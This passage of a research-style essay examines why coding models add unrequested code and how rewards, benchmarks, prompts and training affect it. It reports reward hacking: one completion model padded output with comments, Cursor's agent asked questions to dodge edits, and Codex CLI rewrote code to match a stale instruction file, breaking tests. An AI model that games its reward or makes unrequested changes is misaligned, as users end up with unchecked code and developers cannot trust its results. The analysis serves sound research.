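The earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile shows why these designs may work better together. In that example, checking a bundle of five additions took seven minutes, including two spent separating the wanted parts, and prevented 3.6 minutes of harm. Splitting the bundle saves those two minutes, and marking lets the user examine fewer additions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tool marks one addition in five and that its marks cover half of the harmful ones.

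| What the user examines | Bundle already split? | Minutes spent | Minutes of harm prevented | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five additions | No | 7 | 3.6 | No |
| All five additions | Yes | 5 | 3.6 | No |
| The marked addition | No | 3 | 1.8 | No |
| The marked addition | Yes | 1 | 1.8 | Yes |

Checking is worthwhile only when the tool both splits the bundle and marks the additions reasonably well. If it marked additions at random, it would cover only a fifth of the harmful ones, and a minute of checking would prevent 0.7 minutes of harm. Even in the favorable row, the user prevents only half as much harm as they would by checking everything.

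Tools like InkSync's searches instead make users more likely to recognize a problem. If that likelihood rose from the example's 60% to 90%, examining all five additions in a split bundle would prevent 5.4 minutes of harm for five minutes of work. That would be barely worthwhile, provided the better checks took no longer.

It is unclear whether any of these benefits would last in everyday use. The user studies of splitting, marking and checking observed people in single sessions, on tasks the researchers chose. They also made errors unusually common, with faults in every completion in the highlighting experiment and in about half of InkSync's suggestions. In ordinary work, most highlights and warnings would point to something harmless, and users might learn to ignore them. One programmer in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues did so within minutes, saying of the low-probability highlights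 that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

There is also little evidence on how often people reject a single hunk or flagged edit in their own projects, or whether they later regret the changes they accepted. VibeJam already logs whether users accept the agent's changes, so researchers could give half of its users a separate accept button for each hunk and compare what the two groups keep.

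## Training and prompting models to add less

Splitting, marking and checking help users deal with additions a model has already made. If the model added less, even users who read nothing would keep less unreviewed content. Developers can aim for this by changing what they reward during training, and users can ask for it in their prompts.

### Acceptance as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a coding tool, one readily available reward is whether the user accepted the suggestion. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives the basic formula for the update:

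∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ R(τ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The left side is the direction to change the model's weights, θ, to raise the average reward, J. On the right, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gives to token aₜ after the text so far, sₜ. The gradient of its logarithm is the change in the weights that makes this token more likely. R(τ) is the reward for the whole output, and E is an average over many outputs.

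The formula multiplies every token's term by the same reward. Suppose a user accepts the rewritten invoice function for its loop fix, which takes up five of the function's 100 tokens, and never reads the new error handling. If an acceptance earns a reward of 1, the update makes all 100 tokens more likely, including the error handling.

Over many users, this credit may cancel out. Suppose the model adds the error handling to half of its answers, and users accept 60% of answers with or without it. Accepted answers with the error handling train the model to add it, and accepted answers without it train the model equally strongly to leave it out, so on average nothing changes. Training discourages the addition only if it lowers acceptance, which requires at least some users to notice it. If the addition makes answers look more thorough and raises acceptance to 62%, training encourages it even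 though nobody has examined it.

Users who notice the error handling may not lower the acceptance rate either, because someone who accepts the whole function and then deletes the error handling is counted the same as someone who wanted all of it.

Some training methods give each token its own credit. Lambert explains that one common method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward at each token. This can make the updates less noisy, but the second model also learns from the final reward. If users accept wanted and unwanted additions equally often, the second model can't distinguish them.

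Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trained its completion model on users' acceptances. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size, but the company hasn't published that formula.

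The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want. This is an improvement, but the figures don't measure unwanted code inside accepted suggestions.

GitHub made a similar change to its model for predicting a developer's next edit. Some developers had complained that the model suggested edits too often, so GitHub added training examples in which the right action was to suggest nothing. The last column of the table multiplies the two published changes, treating both as relative.

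| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub also trains this model with a reward from a large reasoning model, which grades each suggested edit against written criteria, including how easy the resulting diff is to read. GitHub regularly analyzes the suggested edits for new kinds of unhelpful edit and updates the criteria. Because this reward does not depend on what users notice, it could penalize an addition that every user overlooks, but only if GitHub's staff have thought to look for it.

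### Retained text as a reward

A model rewarded for the text users keep, rather than the suggestions they accept, gets no credit for anything they delete. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimized Copilot for acceptance rate. GitHub later realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and began to optimize for accepted and retained characters as well.

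However, counting retained characters favors longer suggestions. The companies have not published their full reward formulas, but as an illustration, one completion might have 40 characters, all of them wanted, while a padded one has the same 40 plus 60 that the user didn't ask for.

| Possible reward | Lean | Padded, user deletes 20 characters | Padded, user deletes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (1) or not (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
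| Characters retained | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Share retained | 100% | 80% | 100% |

If the reward is the number of characters retained, the padded completion scores twice as high as the lean one even after the user trims it. The scores are equal only if the user deletes all 60 extra characters. Rewarding the share of characters retained would favor the lean completion when the user trims, but it would also favor very short suggestions, which GitHub was trying to avoid. None of these rewards penalizes the padding in the last column, where the user deletes nothing, perhaps because they didn't read the completion.

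GitHub reports that its new completion model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version trained with reinforcement learning favored longer completions and added too many comments, the kind of failure the illustration suggests. GitHub calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without doing what the developers wanted. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments but doesn't say which part of the reward had caused the problem. This penalty would not have helped with the invoice function, because a program can't find unneeded error handling as easily as it finds comments.

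Cursor ran into the opposite problem. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how the company trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and checks the new version for regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

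Part of the reward for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, came from the edits it made, so it risked no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward always gave it a reason to ask more and edit less. Its editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

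Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users provide the reward, because users are trying to get work done and object when the model fails. This is convincing for failures that users notice. But if nobody reads the invoice function's error handling, nobody complains and the edit persists, so it counts as a success in training.

Users' deletions, such as those recorded in DECODE, are a more precise signal, but people can only delete what they have noticed.

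### Comparing repairs with a known minimal fix

Researchers can avoid relying on users to notice unneeded changes by creating bugs whose smallest fix they already know. Zhu and colleagues started with 400 Python functions that passed their tests. They made one or two small changes to each, such as reversing a comparison, and kept the altered function only if it failed the tests. The smallest fix is to undo those changes. About half of these fixes change a single token, and none affects more than two lines.

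They then measured how far each repair went beyond the minimal fix:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here C is the broken function, G is the minimal fix and M is the model's repair. The distance d is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. It ignores comments and formatting.

For example, suppose a broken function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The minimal fix has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. If a model corrects that token and adds 25 more, its repair has a distance of 26/125, or about 0.21. The excess is about 0.20, close to the leading models' average of 0.195 among repairs that passed the tests.

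Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority judged one repair easier to review, that repair had the lower excess 94.8% of the time.

Bugs that were easy to fix could still lead to large rewrites. Of the six bug types with the most over-editing, errors in slice bounds, which select part of a list, had both the highest success rate (87.4%) and the largest excess (0.353). Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a small error can look like evidence of a wider problem, such as a missing check on the input.

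They also had a model classify 530 of the largest passing repairs. Each repair could belong to more than one category. About 64% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task in a different way instead of repairing the existing code. The repairs changed the function's outputs or side effects in 35% of cases and added features such as plots or reports in 24%. The invoice function's error handling would count as both a fallback and a changed side effect.

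*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures over-editing by precision, the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. A model that changes ten lines to fix a bug that needed only one has a precision of 10%. The main test set has 5,751 programs, each with one to four single-line bugs, and the prompts included an instruction to make minimal edits.

| Model | Tests passed | Edit precision |
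|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% |

All four models passed at similar rates, but more than half of the last two models' line edits were unnecessary. The precision figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary bugs, because the researchers removed 1,838 programs that most of the models repaired perfectly.

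Newer models did better on a harder set, which has multi-line bugs and some programs from whole projects. GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% of the tests with 60.9% precision, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 75.8% with 77.8% precision. A user who chose between them by pass rate would get the one that makes more unnecessary changes.

When Chai and colleagues let models try again up to three times, in some cases with the tests and error messages available, the models fixed more bugs, but the precision of their edits stayed about the same or fell. Claude Code, which could run the tests itself, reached only about 50% precision. Test results show whether the program works, but not which changes were unnecessary.

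### Instructions to preserve existing code

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to change less. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their test with an added instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131. In the 100-token example, this is like adding about 15 unnecessary tokens instead of 25.

The excess fell for all 50 model configurations tested. The success rate rose for 40 of them, and the average gain across all 50 was 2.3 percentage points. The models that over-edited the most improved the most. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, barely changed. The models were evidently already able to make smaller repairs, although about two-thirds of the excess remained.

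*Precise Debugging Benchmark* also suggests that precision depends heavily on the prompt. When Chai and colleagues let models debug freely, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's was below 20%. Tests that ask for minimal edits may therefore overstate how restrained models are when users simply write "fix this".

*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on applying changes from real pull requests to Rust functions. Telling the models to make the smallest possible edit did not consistently shrink their edits or help them succeed. The task may explain the difference from Zhu's result. When one token is wrong, it is fairly clear what to preserve, but a pull request may require substantial changes, so the model has to judge which ones are necessary.

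*CROCODIL* also found that a model's edits depend on which model wrote the code. Each model edited its own functions and functions written by other models. The four open-weight models made smaller edits to their own code in 14 of 16 comparisons, by up to 14%, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. In one example, a model renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td" while making an unrelated edit. Developers who switch between models may therefore get more unrelated changes like this.

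#### When an instruction causes the rewrite

Unwanted changes sometimes come from an instruction the user has forgotten. Coding agents read a file that describes a project's conventions, and this file may be out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify "print" for messages while the code used a logging tool. They then asked Claude Code and Codex CLI to add a feature to each project.

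Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated project file in 20 of 80 runs. In those runs it removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20. The feature request did not include these changes, although the agent could reasonably have read the project file as an instruction to make them.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the code and documentation disagreed, and to point out each inconsistency. With this sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code in any of 160 runs, and all the tests passed. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

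The sentence settles one kind of conflict but doesn't tell agents to edit less in general, so an agent could follow it exactly and still add error handling to the invoice function. It also worked well partly because the code was right and the file was wrong in every project. If a team had just adopted a new convention and updated the file before the code, the same sentence would make agents keep using the old convention.

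### Training for small edits

Training can change what a model does by default, whereas an instruction has to be present every time. But training on correctness alone can make the default worse. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a hardware design language. The table shows the larger model's first-attempt results. A repair counts as minimal if it passes the tests and changes no more than the reference fix.

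| Training | Python: passed | Python: minimal | Verilog: passed | Verilog: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| None, but prompt asks for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Reward for correctness | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Rewarding only correctness taught the model to fix more bugs by rewriting more code. In Verilog, minimal repairs fell from more than a third of all attempts to less than a tenth. Adding edit size to the reward reversed this without lowering the pass rate. The experiment doesn't show how companies train their own coding models, but if they train mainly on test results, this could be one source of over-editing, alongside the human preferences that Parris suspects.

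#### Four ways to teach smaller repairs

Zhu and colleagues compared four training methods on a model with four billion parameters, using 4,141 broken programs:

- **Supervised training.** The model learned to imitate the minimal fixes.
- **Filtered supervised training.** The model wrote eight repairs per program and learned to imitate the three smallest that passed.
- **Preference training.** The model learned to prefer its smallest passing repair over its largest.
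- **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote 16 repairs per program and received a reward for each, based on its test results and excess.

They tested each version on the kinds of bug it had trained on and on 20 new kinds. They also checked whether the model had become worse at general programming, using a separate benchmark on which it originally scored 32.6%.

| Method | Fixed, familiar bugs | Fixed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | Change in general score |
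|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Filtered supervised | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised training produced tiny edits but failed on more than half of the new bugs. The model seems to have memorized how to undo particular changes. Reinforcement learning was the only method that produced small repairs to new bugs without harming the model's other abilities.

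The model also made smaller edits when fixing real bugs in Java, a language that was not in this training. Its average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. However, it fixed only about 7% of these bugs both before and after training, so the result covers very few successful repairs.

#### What to do with a large edit that works

A reward for small edits has to set a price on size. In Zhu's experiment, a repair that failed the tests scored −0.2, and one that passed scored

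0.1 − excess

A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a broken one. This scoring makes sense in a benchmark where a small fix always exists, but for real bugs it could teach a model to give up on repairs that need a lot of new code.

Ke and colleagues use a more cautious method that ignores size until the model can solve a given problem reliably enough. It then compares the correct repairs with one another and takes more off the reward of the larger ones. The penalty has an upper limit, so with a low enough setting, any correct repair scores higher than any incorrect one. The method also doesn't need to know the minimal fix. *CROCODIL* describes a third approach, which multiplies a score for similarity to the original code by a score for building and passing tests, so a tiny edit that doesn't work still scores poorly. This approach halved the edit size of Olmo3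 7B, which had made the largest edits of the five models tested, and improved its test results on code written by every model except itself.

Zhu's and Ke's methods both learn by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so they can only discourage an addition that the model sometimes leaves out. If every attempt at the invoice function contains the same new error handling, the addition lowers all the scores by about the same amount, and the comparison cancels out the effect. Marking uncertain code also misses additions that the model makes every time.

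Rewarding each part of a patch separately might be more precise. *BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to divide the reward for a patch among its changed lines, because some edits fix the bug while others are incidental. When a patch fails, the method uses the error message to identify the lines responsible. But when a patch passes, it labels every changed section as good, including any unneeded error handling.

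Goel and colleagues' test for unneeded blocks could provide better labels. But it would slow training, because each block needs its own test run. If the tests were incomplete, the model would also learn to leave out code that users need.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and individual functions. Agents also make unneeded changes across whole projects, and it is unclear how well the same rewards would work there. None of these experiments covers drafted replies, documents or agent plans, which usually have no tests to show that the shorter version still serves its purpose.

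### Additions that users want

Training a model to add less can also remove things that users would have liked. The benchmarks count every change beyond the minimal fix as excess, even one that prevents a future failure. Developers disagree about how much help they want. Some told GitHub that its edit suggestions were too eager, while others wanted the model to step in immediately and continuously.

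GitHub is considering a model that adapts to each developer by learning from the suggestions they accept, dismiss or ignore. This would suit people who read suggestions before accepting them, but for someone who accepts everything unread, the model could learn to offer suggestions more readily, which would increase the amount of code that nobody checks.

In code repair, few of the extra changes seem to be valuable fixes. Chai and colleagues manually examined patches that passed the tests and fixed every planted bug but also made extra changes. In about two-thirds of the cases, the patch changed code that was already correct, and in only 1.9% it fixed a real bug that the reference solution had missed. The study used short functions with well-defined tasks, so useful additions may be more common in larger projects, where the tests that agents add can catch later bugs.

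Developers' written rules for their models leave room for judgment. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, expects an agent given a vague request to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Neither principle settles whether new error handling is a detail the user left open or a change they didn't authorize. Outsiders also can't easily see how well the models follow such rules, because the public tests OpenAI released in March cover only text conversations, and the company measures agents' behavior internally.

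#### Reporting a problem without fixing it

A model can suggest a useful addition without making it. After fixing the loop, it could write, "If a save fails, the program stops. I haven't changed this, but I could add error handling." The user learns about the option, and the model adds nothing more unless they ask.

An invented example shows when this is better. Suppose a model could make five additions to a patch. One would save the user ten minutes of work, and the other four have no benefit. The other assumptions match the earlier calculations. Each addition has a 2% chance of causing 60 minutes of harm, checking and separating all five takes seven minutes, and a user who checks spots 60% of the harmful ones. Reading a one-sentence report takes ten seconds.

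| Model | User | Benefit | Expected harm | Time spent | Net minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all five additions | Reads nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 | +4 |
| Makes all five additions | Checks everything | 10 | 2.4 | 7 | +0.6 |
| Reports all five | Reads nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports all five | Reads the reports and requests the useful one | 10 | 1.2 | 0.8 | +8 |

Reporting is the best option if the user reads the reports and can recognize the useful one. If the user reads nothing, making the additions is better in this example, so the objection has some merit. The answer changes if the useful addition saves less than six minutes, or if the harm is much greater, as it might be for an agent that could email customers or delete files.

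Agents can report conflicts between code and documentation when asked. With Xu and Wu's sentence in place, both agents did so in all 160 runs. Every project contained real conflicts, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would report problems that don't exist.

Reporting a conflict doesn't help much if the agent acts anyway. Without the added sentence, Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the outdated file in 86% of its choices in those runs. The user learned about the problem only after the agent had written code that didn't match the project.

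Reports could also become another kind of padding. A model rewarded for reporting problems might list dozens of trivial ones, much as GitHub's early model added too many comments, and users would soon stop reading the reports. Another agent might treat a report as an instruction, as happened when a reviewing agent's question led to extra code in the Astropy patch.
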